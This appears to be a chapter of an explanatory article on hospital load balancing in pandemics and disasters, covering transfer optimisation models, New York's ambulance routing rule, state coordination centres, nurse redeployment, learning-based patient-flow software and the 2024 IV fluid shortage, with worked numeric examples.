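- Clinical fit: s(i,j,t) is zero for any patients whom hospital j can't treat. Tabatabaee, El Baz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Hospital Capacity During Pandemics*, write this limit patient by patient, so that nobody goes to a hospital that can't handle a case that severe.

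Length of stay comes in through n(i,t), the number of patients in the hospital:

n(i,t) = earlier patients still there + Σ R(t − u) × [arrivals + transfers in − transfers out on day u] + transfers out today

The sum runs over every day u up to today, and R(k) is the share of patients still in hospital k days after admission. Suppose 40% of patients stay at least a week. If a hospital sends ten patients elsewhere on a Monday, it has about four more free beds the following Monday than it otherwise would. The last term adds today's outgoing patients back to the hospital they are leaving, because a transfer takes up staff at both ends. So the sending hospital gets no relief until the next day.

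Because the formula contains only sums, standard software can solve it quickly even for a whole state. Solving it takes longer if the answer must be in whole patients, a requirement that matters when the numbers are small. Either way, the result is the number of patients to send along each route, and clinicians still have to choose which patients to send.

The formula also assumes that one central planner makes the decisions, has all the data, and can count on every hospital to obey, and this assumption causes most of the later problems.

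### A worked example

Three hospitals have 100 beds each and expect 118, 90 and 80 patients. The last column shows what happens if every forecast is 6 patients too low.

| Hospital | Expected patients | Room | Room if the forecast is 6 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 | 18 too many | 24 too many |
| B | 90 | 10 free | 4 free |
| C | 80 | 20 free | 14 free |

Under the basic forecast, 18 transfers remove the overflow. If B is nearer than C, a distance penalty makes the software fill B first, sending 10 patients there and 8 to C. In this one-day example, each transfer prevents one patient-day above capacity, so the software recommends all 18 as long as c is below 1. Over a longer period, each transfer prevents more, because the patient would have occupied the bed for several days.

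This plan leaves B with no free bed for its own next patient. Planners can avoid this by setting the software to use only 95% of the beds. A then has 23 patients too many. B and C together can take only 20 of them, so A needs 3 surge beds (extra beds that staff open for the emergency).

A planner might prefer to keep all three hospitals equally full, which sounds fairer but takes more transfers. With 288 patients, each hospital would have 96, so A has to send away 22 patients instead of 18. This goal also keeps patients moving on days when no hospital is over capacity. When Parker and colleagues compared the two goals on real Covid-19 data in 2020, equalising the load took 1,065 transfers, while minimising overflow took 394. Without any transfers, the fullest hospital reached 205% of its capacity, and equalising brought that down to 160%. To judge whether this reduction justifies nearly three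 times as many transfers, planners need to know how much worse care gets at 205% than at 160%, which the formula doesn't include.

Small transfers can also not be worthwhile, because some of the work is the same for one patient as for ten. *Dynamic Transfer Policies for Parallel Queues* (Chan, Park and Sarhangian, 2024) includes a fixed cost for setting up a transfer and a cost per patient that grows with distance. If the setup is as bad as five patient-days above capacity, moving one patient to save two patient-days isn't worthwhile, but moving six to save twelve probably is. A sensible program would then transfer patients only when the imbalance is large.

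### Allowing for a wrong forecast

Robust optimisation means choosing a plan that still works if forecasts are wrong by a stated amount. Suppose each of the three forecasts may be 6 patients too low. A then has to find places for 24 patients, but B and C can safely take only 4 and 14. A can therefore transfer 18 patients, and the hospitals need surge beds for the other 6. If the original forecasts turn out to be right, staff will have prepared those 6 beds unnecessarily.

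Part of this loss comes from deciding early. If only one forecast is 6 too low, there are 294 patients for 300 beds. A coordinator who waits to see which forecast was wrong can place everyone, but a plan fixed in advance can't, because it has to work whether the extra patients turn up at A, B or C. So when ambulances are quick to arrange, it may be better to prepare the transfers but choose the destinations late.

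Assuming the worst everywhere at once is usually too cautious. The 2020 model therefore lets planners limit the number of days on which a hospital's forecast can be wrong. The 2024 version ignores scenarios in which the forecast's average error would be much larger than in the past.

This makes the plans cheaper but removes protection against unprecedented surges. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations may fail if demand goes outside the expected range. Their own forecasting software shows how this could happen. It did well in normal periods and at the start of surges, but it didn't keep up with the steep rise in patients in the worst weeks of that winter, probably because its data had included no wave that large.

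Some researchers are trying software that learns by trial and error where to send patients, but a policy learned before a surge can be wrong during it. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that relies less on what it has learned, and tries more alternatives, when recent events look unlikely given its earlier experience. It outperformed similar programs on a task that involved allocating Covid-19 patients to hospitals. In a real surge, unlike in a simulation, trying alternatives could harm patients, because it would mean sending them somewhere partly to find out what happens.

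### What transfers could have done in past waves

The 2020 study tested the formula on Covid-19 data from New Jersey, Texas and Miami. In each case, the best plan needed at least 85% less surge capacity than the hospitals actually needed. These gains depend on hospitals following the plan, as the formula assumes they will.

The 2024 study is more realistic because it covers hospitals in one group that can already cooperate. It examines about 350 Covid-19 admissions to intensive care between 15 December 2021 and 15 February 2022. Parker and colleagues combined the transfer formula with a second one that chooses which groups of beds to convert for Covid-19 patients. They found that 32 transfers over 63 days, about one every two days, would have reduced the need for surge capacity by nearly 90%. Sixteen transfers would have halved the need, and 40 would have eliminated it.

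Each transfer saved an average of about 17 bed-days of surge capacity (one bed-day is one bed for one day). The average is probably this high partly because the hospitals converted beds in groups averaging 9.4 beds. One patient over capacity can force a hospital to open a whole group, so moving that patient saves much more than one bed.

The main weakness is that the study was retrospective. The software planned with the demand that hospitals had recorded, in effect a perfect forecast. With the real forecasts, which lagged behind at the peak, the 32 transfers might have gone to the wrong places or come too late. The study also measured beds, not how patients fared. Still, even half the benefit would justify one ambulance journey every two days.

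Parker and colleagues reject full automation because, they write, hospitals are complex and the stakes are high. They want to give people better data and recommendations. Their software doesn't choose which patients to transfer, and it lets hospital managers decide how to weigh transfers against surge beds.

Ontario provides a test against decisions that people made. Sarhangian, Chan and colleagues report in *Optimizing Inter-facility Patient Transfer Decisions During a Pandemic* that the province's hospitals transferred more than 3,000 patients in the first three waves of Covid-19, including 1,133 in April 2021. A group of officials for the Toronto area, which accounted for 64% of the transfers, met daily or weekly to review current and projected occupancy and propose moves.

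The resulting study, *Optimizing Interhospital Patient Transfer Decisions*, uses data from 17 hospitals. It models each hospital as two linked queues, one for the wards and one for intensive care, because patients move between the two and a full ward can keep patients from leaving intensive care. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so the researchers approximated the patients as a steady flow, like water, and found the best transfers for that simplified model.

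Compared with no transfers, their policy reduced the expected number of patient-days above 95% of capacity by up to 48.4% on the wards and 26.4% in intensive care. It also did better than the transfers officials had chosen. Moving only Covid-19 patients was enough to get these benefits, and each additional transfer helped less than the one before. Like the Johns Hopkins figures, these come from a model, and they are the best results the researchers obtained.

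The official transfers did worse because officials had mainly tried to share Covid-19 patients evenly among hospitals. The study found that pursuing this goal alone can make overcrowding worse. In an invented example, two hospitals have 100 beds each. East has 30 Covid-19 patients and 55 others, and West has 10 Covid-19 patients and 88 others. To even out the Covid-19 patients, East sends 10 of them to West. Each hospital then has 20 Covid-19 patients, but East has 75 patients in total and West has 108.

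Software would make this mistake faster and more consistently than a committee. The remedy in the Ontario study was to add total occupancy to the goal, which greatly reduced overcrowding and made the distribution of Covid-19 patients only slightly less even.

### New York's ambulance rule

New York City went further than a simulation. Its ambulances normally take each patient to the closest suitable hospital. In the spring of 2020 this overloaded hospitals in residential parts of Queens and the Bronx, while the business districts had emptied out. The Fire Department, which runs the ambulance system, worked with Columbia University on a different rule for the next surge. Lelo de Larrea, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating New York City Hospital Load Balancing During COVID-19*, describe how it works:

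1. The department divides the city into nearly 2,400 small areas. Under the normal rule, each area has a closest hospital for each type of patient.
2. At the start of the day, the software estimates how many patients ambulances will collect from each area, using the average of the last three days.
3. It multiplies this by 0.4, the share of ambulance patients assumed to need a bed.
4. It takes the latest number of free beds at each hospital and the driving time from each area to each hospital.
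5. It assigns every area to one hospital so that the total driving time is as short as possible and no hospital expects more admissions than it has free beds.
6. Ambulances use the new map for that day, but only for patients who aren't critically ill.

In symbols, the software minimises Σ f(i) × T(i,j) × x(i,j), where f(i) is the expected number of patients from area i, T(i,j) is the driving time from area i to hospital j, and x(i,j) is 1 if the software sends patients from area i to hospital j and 0 if not.

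Suppose that two areas are each expected to have 10 ambulance patients, 4 of whom will need beds. Both areas are 6 minutes from a hospital with 5 free beds, which is enough for only one area's patients. The next hospital has plenty of beds and is 9 minutes from the first area and 14 minutes from the second. Sending the first area's patients there adds 30 minutes of driving in total, and sending the second area's patients adds 80, so the software reroutes the first area's patients.

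Lelo de Larrea and colleagues tested the rule on the real emergency calls from 25 March to 7 April 2020, when the city had more than 5,500 incidents a day instead of the usual 4,000 or so. With the closest-hospital rule, several simulated hospitals became badly overloaded. With the new rule, a few went slightly over capacity for short periods. Patients paid for this with longer journeys:

| Minutes | Closest hospital | Load balancing |
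|---|---|---|
| Average journey to hospital | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Longest 5% of journeys, at least | 14.3 | 19.1 |
| Longest 1% of journeys, at least | 17.8 | 23.4 |
| Average time for an ambulance to reach a patient | 6.6 | 6.7 |

An extra minute and a half is unlikely to hurt someone with a broken wrist. The longest journeys are more worrying, and they are the reason for leaving out critical patients. The evidence is also limited, since each column comes from a single run of a model that the researchers hadn't formally validated. They excluded walk-in patients and assumed that every hospital could treat everyone.

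The formula caps each hospital's expected admissions at its number of free beds, whereas the Johns Hopkins formula allows overflow but penalises it. On a normal day New York has about 2,900 ambulance journeys to hospital, so the city needs about 1,160 free beds at the start of the day to meet the rule. With fewer, no map satisfies the limits and the software can't produce one, on the kind of day for which the city wanted the rule. The obvious fix is to allow overflow at a high penalty.

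The Fire Department adopted the rule, partly because of simulations like this one, making it a rare case of an optimisation formula that has changed where real patients go in an emergency. Lelo de Larrea and colleagues report no results from its use, however, so their paper is evidence that the rule is practical but not that it reduced overcrowding or saved lives.

It is also hard to place on the scale from displaying information to acting alone. Dispatchers and ambulance crews still take part in each decision, but once the map changes, a whole neighbourhood's patients go to a different hospital by default, and the crews have little reason to question it.

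### Coordination centres run by people

In practice, most load balancing has depended on people making phone calls. The United States has no national system for coordinating patient transfers (Henry, Funsten and colleagues, 2024, *Interfacility Patient Transfers During COVID-19 Pandemic*), so some states and cities set up their own centres during the pandemic.

The broadest evidence comes from a study by Richert and colleagues, which covers 441,709 transfers of adults between June 2020 and December 2022 in eight states (Alaska, Colorado, Idaho, Maryland, North Carolina, Oregon, Utah and Virginia). They compared the weekly number of transfers before and after each state opened its centre.

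Transfers rose by 35% at first (plausible range 5% to 74%), then declined at average levels of strain. The researchers suggest that the centres may have cleared a backlog of patients waiting to move, which would explain both the rise and the decline.

The results for the busiest periods are more encouraging. Before the centres opened, transfers didn't increase when hospitals became fuller. About 40 weeks after opening, each step up a ten-step scale of strain was associated with 23% more transfers. Coordination centres are meant to produce this increase, but 40 weeks is longer than most disasters last. If the delay reflects the time people need to learn to work together, a state that opens its centre on the day of an earthquake will get little of the benefit.

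The study did not test automation, because people ran these centres, and seven of the eight collected their bed data by hand. It also measured transfers, not survival. More transfers could mean that more patients reached the care they needed, or that ambulances moved more people who would have done equally well where they were. The first increase in transfers was largest, at 46%, among the least sick patients. Among those rated critical it was 14%, which could be chance, although transfers by specialist critical care ambulances rose by 52%. The study also had no comparison group of states without centres, so some of the change may have other causes.

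Washington State's centre opened in March 2020 and had received 3,821 requests by 21 April 2022, almost three-quarters of them from rural hospitals, according to *The Statewide Patient Load Balancing Work* (Mitchell, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). A hospital first tries its usual partners. If they all refuse, it calls a critical care nurse at the centre, who looks for a suitable hospital using bed data, distance, available ambulances and regular reports from the regions. An emergency physician is on call for difficult cases.

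These requests led to 2,025 transfers. In another 797 cases, one of the hospital's own earlier requests succeeded before the centre had finished looking. In the remaining 1,796, the hospital decided to keep the patient after all. An automated system that booked an ambulance and a bed at the first request would have been wrong almost half the time, unless hospitals could easily cancel.

When the large specialist hospitals filled up, the centre's nurses also moved some recovering patients from there to small rural hospitals, which freed specialist beds for people who had nowhere else to go. The Johns Hopkins formula can't recommend these transfers because it covers only new arrivals.

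### When the bed count is old

Even a correct bed count causes trouble if it is late. Suppose hospital B has 10 free beds and hospital C has 20. Twelve patients an hour need a bed, and the software sends each one to whichever hospital lists more free beds. The listed counts update every two hours.

| Time | Shown for B | Shown for C | Really free at B | Really free at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
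| 13:00 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 14:00, before the refresh | 10 | 20 | 10 | 4 too few |

All 24 patients go to C, which ends up 4 over capacity while B still has 10 empty beds. This happens even though each decision was correct based on what the screen showed.

Queueing theorists study this as a problem of delayed information, which typically makes the crowd swing from one queue to the other. Suppose each hospital also discharges 6 patients an hour, so that total discharges match arrivals. In the first two hours, C receives 24 patients and discharges 12, so its free beds fall from 20 to 8. B receives nobody, and its free beds rise from 10 to 22. The screen then refreshes, and everyone goes to B. Two hours later, B is back to 10 free beds and C to 20, and the cycle starts again.

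In this example, the swing equals the busy hospital's net gain of 6 patients an hour multiplied by the time between refreshes. The swing is 6 beds with hourly data and 12 with two-hourly data. With four-hourly data it is 24, enough to put C over capacity in every cycle. More patients per hour also make the swing larger, so a system that works well on an ordinary day can start to swing in a disaster without any change to the software.

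The most direct remedy is to count patients who are on their way. As soon as the software assigns someone to C, it subtracts one from C's free beds. After 10 patients, C and B both show 10 free beds, and the software then alternates between them. By 14:00 C has received 17 patients and B 7, and each has 3 beds left.

The software should hold a patient's bed reservation until the hospital's count includes that patient. Cancelling it when the patient arrives is an easy mistake. If the count won't be updated for another hour, the patient is missing from both the reservations and the count, so the bed looks free. If the software holds the reservation after that update, it counts the patient twice.

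Several hospitals can also reserve beds for the same patient. In Washington, hospitals put the same patient on several waiting lists, and once one hospital had accepted, there was no way to tell the others. ASPR TRACIE's *Medical Operations Coordination Centers (MOCC)/ Patient Load-Balancing* (2022), which includes lessons from ten states, describes cases in which several hospitals each believed they had accepted the same patient. If three hospitals hold a bed for one person, two beds stay empty unnecessarily. A single shared list would prevent this. One state tried to create one, but some of the larger hospital groups resisted and nobody used it.

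The software can also spread patients across hospitals instead of sending everyone to the emptiest one, which works even with old data. If it divides the 24 patients in proportion to the free beds, 8 go to B and 16 to C, leaving 2 and 4 beds free. New York's rule is similar. Its bed counts can be a day old, but it compares them with the whole day's expected admissions at once, so it doesn't keep sending patients to whichever hospital looks emptiest. It can still go wrong if walk-in patients fill a hospital by noon.

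Staff can also catch outdated bed counts. Washington's centre had to work with some counts that refreshed every 30 to 60 minutes and others that hospitals updated only once a day. But a nurse there usually needs the receiving hospital to agree to a transfer, and whoever answers the phone knows whether beds are still free. A system that books beds automatically loses this check, so it needs fresher data.

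### Hospitals that turn ambulances away early

Hospitals can also defeat load balancing by protecting themselves. In New York, as in many cities, a hospital that can't cope may ask for diversion, so that ambulances temporarily take patients elsewhere. This is reasonable when one hospital is full and its neighbours aren't. But every diversion sends more patients to the neighbours, which can anticipate the increase.

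Suppose two hospitals each normally receive 4 ambulances an hour. If one diverts ambulances, the other receives all 8. If both divert, the patients still have to go somewhere, so each hospital receives 4 again.

| | South open | South diverting |
|---|---|---|
| North open | North 4, South 4 | North 8, South 0 |
| North diverting | North 0, South 8 | North 4, South 4 |

North always receives fewer ambulances if it diverts. If South is open, North gets none instead of 4, and if South is diverting, North gets 4 instead of 8. The same is true for South. So a hospital that cares only about its own emergency department has a reason to divert before it is full, in case the other does so first.

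When both hospitals divert, each receives 4 ambulances an hour, the same as if neither did. This is harmful when South really is full and North has space, because North has already started diverting to avoid a rush, so South can't send ambulances to North's empty beds. Software that automatically requests diversion at a set occupancy could make this worse, since hospitals would compete to set the lowest threshold.

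Hospitals are similarly cautious about transfers. Many of the states that ASPR TRACIE reviewed had trouble persuading hospitals with free beds to take part in them. In one state, hospitals were reluctant to share their data because it would reveal their weaknesses. In another, small hospitals feared that big ones would use the system to take their patients. Insurers also don't always pay for a transfer whose only purpose is to relieve a crowded hospital.

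One answer is to let someone who can see all the hospitals decide when to divert ambulances. New York's dispatch system can redirect them by itself, for instance when too many have been stuck outside an emergency department for too long. The ambulance service can observe these delays without relying on what the hospital chooses to report, so a hospital gains less by requesting diversion early.

It also helps to promise hospitals that accepting transfers won't overload them. An optional limit in the 2020 version of the Johns Hopkins formula prevents transfers from pushing a hospital over capacity or worsening an existing overflow. In the three-hospital example, this limit means that transfers from A will never put B or C above 100 patients, provided the forecasts are right.

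Centres can rarely force a hospital to accept a patient, and none of the eight that Richert and colleagues studied could. During the Delta wave of 2021, however, Washington's hospitals agreed that one of them, chosen by rotation, would have to take a patient if every other attempt to place them failed. The patient's life or limb had to be in danger, and their condition had to be likely to get worse within 8 to 12 hours. By April 2022 Washington's centre had used this power during only one 72-hour period, for three patients. The power may have been more useful as a threat. The centre also began asking senior executives to take part whenever their hospital wanted to refuse a patient.

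### The journey

Transferring a patient carries risks that bed counts don't measure. Richert and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe transfers during the pandemic as generally safe, but doctors presumably didn't transfer patients who were too unstable to travel. If software set a target for the number of transfers and staff felt bound to meet it, they might start to move sicker patients, and the earlier safety record would no longer apply.

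Waiting for a transfer can be as dangerous as the journey. In Washington, some transfers took 12 to 48 hours to arrange, and a few critically ill patients died before they could be moved. Mitchell and colleagues call these deaths rare but don't give a number. A plan that assumes every transfer happens the same day, as the Johns Hopkins formula does, will count these patients as safely placed.

Transfers also tie up ambulances. In the eight states, half of the transfers took longer than 55 minutes and a quarter took longer than about 83. With the drive back and a handover at each end, a 55-minute transfer might occupy a crew for two and a half hours. The 18 transfers in the worked example would then need 45 ambulance-hours, or nearly two ambulances for a full 24 hours. A city can probably spare two ambulances, but in rural areas, where long transfers strained ambulance services during the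 pandemic, they might be the only ones available to respond to a heart attack.

Distance also matters to the patient's family. A relative who could visit a nearby hospital every day may not manage a four-hour drive, and may be the person who knows the patient's medicines, speaks for the patient or takes them home. A distance penalty captures some of this, but the right penalty is different for someone who lives alone and for a frightened child. Tabatabaee and colleagues simply assigned costs of 10, 15, 20 and 25 to four receiving hospitals in their simulation. Such numbers are made up, however precise they look, and they determine who is sent far away. One of the eight state centres placed patients without regard to their own or their family's wishes.

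Many transferred patients also have to come back, as the burn patients from Crans-Montana did. Ontario Health's *Operational Direction for Acute Hospitals on the Repatriation Process Within Ontario* states that people should get the right care as close to home as possible. Hospitals that send patients away for specialist treatment should take them back once it is complete. If a surge plan followed the same principle, its 18 transfers could mean 36 journeys, but the Johns Hopkins formula counts only the journey out.

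## Reassigning beds, staff and supplies

A transfer that takes 12 hours to arrange doesn't help a patient who needs a bed now, so hospitals also have to make better use of the beds, staff and supplies they already have. The table lists the five main changes they can make, with rough times that depend heavily on preparation.

| Change | What software needs to know | Time to take effect | How hard it is to undo |
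|---|---|---|---|
| Open unlicensed beds (more than the hospital may normally run) | Which spaces have oxygen and equipment, and which nurses are free | Hours | Easy once the patients have left |
| Cancel planned operations | Each patient's expected stay, and how long the operation can wait | Days | Surgery can restart, but the patients have still waited |
| Discharge patients early | Who will need hospital treatment in the next few days, and who can manage at home | Hours | Hard if a patient gets worse at home |
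| Move nurses | Skills, hours already worked, home hospital, willingness to go | Minutes within a hospital, up to two weeks between hospitals | Easy after the shift or posting ends |
| Restrict a supply | Stock, daily use, and which patients can't do without it | Days to weeks | Easy to switch off |

### Finding beds

*Hospital Surge Capacity* (Toerper, Kelen and colleagues, 2017) describes Surge, a free web tool that estimates how many extra patients a hospital could take after a sudden disaster such as an explosion. A planner enters the hospital's details, and the tool simulates the next seven days many times, with random variation, to estimate how many beds would be free for disaster patients. The planner can add three measures to the simulation: opening unlicensed beds, cancelling planned admissions, and reverse triage, which means discharging the inpatients who can most safely leave.

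Toerper and colleagues tried the tool on a large city hospital, a midsize community hospital and a small rural one, each meant to be typical of the United States. Without any of the measures, surge capacity ranged from 7% of staffed beds at the large hospital to 22% at the small one. With all three, it was between 30% and 40%. The measures helped the large hospital most because it started out fuller and had more planned admissions to cancel. A higher percentage at a small hospital can still mean fewer beds. For example, 22% of 50 beds is 11, while 7% of 600 is 42.

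Cancelling operations frees beds gradually. If 20 surgical patients normally arrive each day and stay for three days, cancelling all of them frees 20 beds on the first day, 40 on the second and 60 from the third day on. Cancelling day surgery frees nurses and anaesthetists but no overnight beds. Software also needs data on which patients can wait, because cancelling a hip replacement or a tumour removal may free the same bed for the same three days but carry different risks for the patient.

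### Sending patients home early

Reverse triage depends on predicting which patients won't need hospital treatment over the next few days. Dunne (2018), in *A Model of Creating Inpatient Hospital Surge Capacity Through Early Discharge*, tested such predictions by asking nurses at UCLA Health in Los Angeles to imagine a disaster and decide which patients could leave or move to a lower level of care. The nurses made 42 assessments using their own judgement and 42 using a structured form. Dunne checked the patients' charts 96 hours later to see whether they had needed any of a list of critical treatments.

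The nurses made six mistakes using their own judgement and five using the form. With each method, four of the mistakes were keeping a patient who could have left. The rest were decisions to discharge a patient unsafely, two by judgement and one by the form, a difference that could easily be chance. When the form marked a patient as safe to leave, it was right about 98% of the time, so about two in every 100 patients discharged on its advice would need critical treatment within four days. The study didn't send any patients home, so it can't show how they would have managed there.

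Dunne suggests linking such assessments to live patient records. Software could then keep an up-to-date list of patients who might be able to leave. The records cover drugs and test results well, but they may not show whether a patient lives alone or, after an earthquake, still has a house.

Patients who get worse at home after an early discharge need an ambulance and an emergency bed just when both are scarce. They look like ordinary new patients in a bed count built from admission and discharge messages, so someone has to link the two stays to notice that the early discharge failed.

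### Moving nurses

A hospital usually already has a nurse for a bed it frees by discharging a patient, but not for one it adds in a converted lounge. Surge doesn't simulate staff or supplies, so its totals are best read as an upper limit. At one nurse for every two intensive care patients, 20 extra intensive care beds need 10 more nurses on every shift.

*A full response chain surge capacity test of a small rural hospital* describes a Norwegian exercise that simulated a tunnel crash involving a bus, a lorry and a motorcycle. The hospital first ran short of emergency department capacity, surgeons and anaesthetists. Intensive care avoided running out of beds and staff because the hospital transferred patients to a trauma centre.

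Indiana University Health, a group of 16 hospitals, has tried moving nurses between its sites. At first, managers decided around 5 a.m. who should travel that day. Few nurses took part, because they wanted more notice. The group now makes tentative assignments two weeks ahead, and each morning managers can cancel them or add new ones.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals*, turned this arrangement into a robust optimisation problem. The software first decides how many nurses to book from each hospital to each other hospital on each day. Every morning, once it has that day's demand, it decides how many will actually go. It tries to minimise this total:

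total = cost of bookings + cost of same-day additions + cancellation fees + penalty × nurses short

A hospital's nurse shortage is the number of nurses it needs minus the number it has, counting its own nurses who are present and any visiting nurses, with a minimum of zero. Nurses who travel far stay for a set number of days, so assigning them now limits the assignments that can be made later.

The plan's behaviour depends on its costs, which Liu and colleagues measure in units of the daily bonus for working away from home. For a one-day move between two fairly close hospitals, a booked nurse costs 2.2 units, a same-day nurse 2.8, a cancelled booking 0.11 and a missing nurse 15. If the probability that a hospital will need a particular extra nurse is q, booking costs 2.2q + 0.11(1 − q) on average and waiting until the day costs 2.8q, so booking is cheaper whenever q is above about 15%. When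 q is just above that threshold, the hospital would cancel more than four bookings out of five. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that people whose plans keep changing like this may stop volunteering.

The model allows for forecasts of nurse demand that are wrong by up to a chosen number of nurses at any hospital on any day. For each of several forecasts, it finds the most expensive demand within that margin, then picks the plan with the lowest average cost across these cases. Each week it resets the margin based on what worked best the week before.

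Liu and colleagues tested the robust plan in a simulation of four hospitals over 27 weeks, with forecasts based on the previous three weeks. While demand was rising, the robust plan cost 2% to 6% less than a plan that assumed the forecasts were correct, because the forecasts lagged behind demand. Once demand levelled off or fell, the two plans cost almost the same.

Letting nurses travel between any two hospitals, instead of only to and from the central one, was a much simpler change and saved more, cutting costs by 23% to 35%. In the main test it also roughly halved the number of moves, from about 292 a week to 149. Previously, one nurse might go from the east to the centre to replace another who had gone from the centre to the west. A hospital group should probably relax travel rules like these before it buys an optimiser.

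The model has two weaknesses that matter in disasters. It assumes that hospitals can get same-day nurses by paying more, which Indiana's early experience makes doubtful. It also combines the nurses needed on general wards and in intensive care into one number per hospital. Ten ward nurses could therefore fill a shortage of ten intensive care nurses, and the roster would look full while people worked outside their competence. The American Hospital Association's *Strategies for Medical Surge Management During Public Health Emergencies* recommends cross-training staff. Software would need an up-to-date record of who has had that training.

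### Programs that learn to manage patient flow

Researchers have also tried software that learns by trial and error inside a single hospital. In *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization*, Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) gave each department its own program. Each program chooses how much to speed up discharges (by 0, 5, 10 or 15%) and what share of incoming patients to admit (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). It loses points for queues, occupancy above 85%, the risk of discharging patients too soon and extra staffing. In the coordinated version, each program also receives a running summary of its neighbours' recent choices.

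The researchers tested the programs for 4,000 simulated hours, with arrivals 25% above normal, in a simulator built from about 60,000 real admissions. In some runs the learned programs always took the top-rated action, and in others they sometimes picked another at random.

| Method | Total delay, some random choices (hours) | Total delay, always the top choice (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated programs | 2,081 | 3,974 |
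| Separate programs | 2,790 | 463,039 |

The total delay was 117,478 hours with no intervention and 43,149 hours with a simple threshold rule. The separate programs almost eliminated the delay when they made some choices at random. When only that randomness was removed, they made the delay four times worse than doing nothing. A hospital would probably switch the randomness off to protect patients, and so would not be using the version that did well.

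The coordinated programs did well both ways, but nearly all of the benefit came from limiting who could enter each department. When Zhang and colleagues removed the programs' control over admissions, the delay rose to 226,231 hours, compared with only 3,991 when they removed the faster discharges instead. If the delay total leaves out patients whom a department holds back, part of the gain is refused care, and in a real hospital those patients would still be in a corridor or an ambulance.

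Premature discharges from intensive care were far less common under the simulated programs than in the real hospital (0.2% against 2.6%). But this measure covers only the timing and route of a move, not whether the patient got worse afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't model staff fatigue, so their simulated departments can work faster for over five months without staff getting tired.

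### The fluid shortage of 2024

Changing a care rule through software has a much better real-world record. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene damaged a North Carolina factory that supplied about 60% of intravenous fluids in the United States, the salt solution and similar liquids that hospitals drip into patients' veins. The shortage affected nearly 90% of the hospitals in one survey, although all had plans for one, according to ASPR TRACIE's summary of *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*.

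*Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of Utah Hospital, is one of the most detailed accounts. The hospital began its campaign to conserve fluids on 1 October, and its pharmacy committee approved the measures on 7 October. By 8 October, staff had checked every order set (a prepared list of orders that a doctor can sign together) and removed any preselected fluids. They had also added an alert that appeared when a doctor ordered a very slow drip, or any fluids for a patient who could eat and drink.

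Before the change, a patient could get fluids because a doctor hadn't unticked a box. Afterwards, doctors could still order fluids, but patients no longer got them unless a doctor asked for them.

Other hospitals made similar changes:

- An Oregon emergency department started with staff education, then changed its nursing protocols, and finally added a pop-up alert and a set of orders for giving fluids by mouth. Jenkins, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems-based Emergency Department Intervention to Conserve Intravenous Fluids*, describe three tiers of restriction, the strictest of which it labelled "crisis".
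- Three New York emergency departments made doctors confirm that a large bag of fluid was necessary before they could order it, according to Moreira, McCormack and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Emergency Department Intravenous-Fluid Conservation Strategies During a National Shortage*.
- A group of 12 hospitals combined live monitoring of records with prompts in its software, as described in IVTeam's *How to manage an intravenous fluid shortage crisis*.
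- Four children's hospitals issued guidelines for their intensive care units but used no pop-up alerts. Dixon, Odum and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use*, report the result.

| Source | Change in fluid use | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 5.5 to 3.5 bags per admission (−36%) | Slightly more kidney injury; no significant change in dialysis, intensive care transfers or deaths |
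| Jenkins and colleagues | 56.3 to 24.8 litres a day (−56%) | Returns within 48 hours 3.84% to 3.98%; deaths within 24 hours 0.20% to 0.16% |
| Moreira and colleagues | 22.9% fewer orders | Not measured |
| IVTeam | −44% at the peak | No significant change in kidney injury or deaths |
| Dixon and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change in deaths |

It's hard to say how much of this the software achieved, because every hospital that cut its use also sent emails, held meetings or trained staff. In Oregon, use was already falling before the alert began, though the largest drop came afterwards. Results from the children's units suggest that advice alone may not be enough, but their patients were very ill and may have had less unnecessary fluid to give up. In New York, the share of visits with a large fluid order fell from 41.8% to 30.8% and went back up to 39.6% after the hospitals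 switched off the alert, but the shortage had also eased by then.

The Utah figure should also be adjusted for length of stay, because patients' average stay fell from 5.5 days to 4.9 and patients use fewer bags during shorter stays. Bag use per day in hospital fell by about 29%, compared with 36% before the adjustment.

The safety results are mostly reassuring. Kidney injury in Utah rose from 11.0% to 12.0%, possibly because patients received less fluid, but severe kidney injury didn't increase. The Oregon death rates represent about nine deaths in one month and seven in another, too few to detect anything but a very large increase in mortality. The largest study covered 1.1 million visits to children's emergency departments at 42 hospitals and found no rise in return visits that led to admission, according to UVA Department of Emergency Medicine's *Dr. Kathleen Noorbakhsh Contributes to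 National Study on Pediatric IV Fluid Use* (2025).

These hospitals were probably able to cut so much because they had been giving a lot of fluid to people who could drink. The same approach would be more dangerous with a drug that hospitals rarely waste. Even the limits on fluids needed exceptions, and Utah's alert ran for 50 days before staff excluded intensive care and certain order sets, including the one for diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which patients need a lot of fluid.

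Oregon's alert was also delayed until late October, because the software took longer to develop and approve than the training did. In one survey, 54% of health care providers had ten days' supply of fluids or less. A hospital with so little stock needs to build and test its alert before a shortage starts.

### The backlog

In the same survey, 17% of providers were starting to cancel planned procedures. Suppose a hospital normally does 40 planned operations a day and cancels them all for 10 working days, leaving a backlog of 400 patients. If it can then do 44 operations a day while 40 new patients a day join the list, it needs 100 working days to catch up. If it can do only 42, it needs 200 days. *Optimizing Emergency Response in Hospitals* (2025), a review of 142 studies, lists the recovery of planned care as hard to predict.

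Bed software can easily miss all this. None of the ten OPEL measures counts postponed operations, and Surge covers only the next seven days. A cancelled operation appears on a bed screen only as an empty bed, so a program that minimises overcrowding will treat cancellation as harmless. The remedy is to show the number of postponed patients, and how long each can safely wait, next to the bed count, and to add a penalty for delay to the program's goal. Some of the 400 will get worse and arrive at the emergency department before their new date, and they will look like new demand unless someone has kept the list of postponed patients.

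## Changing the order in which patients are treated

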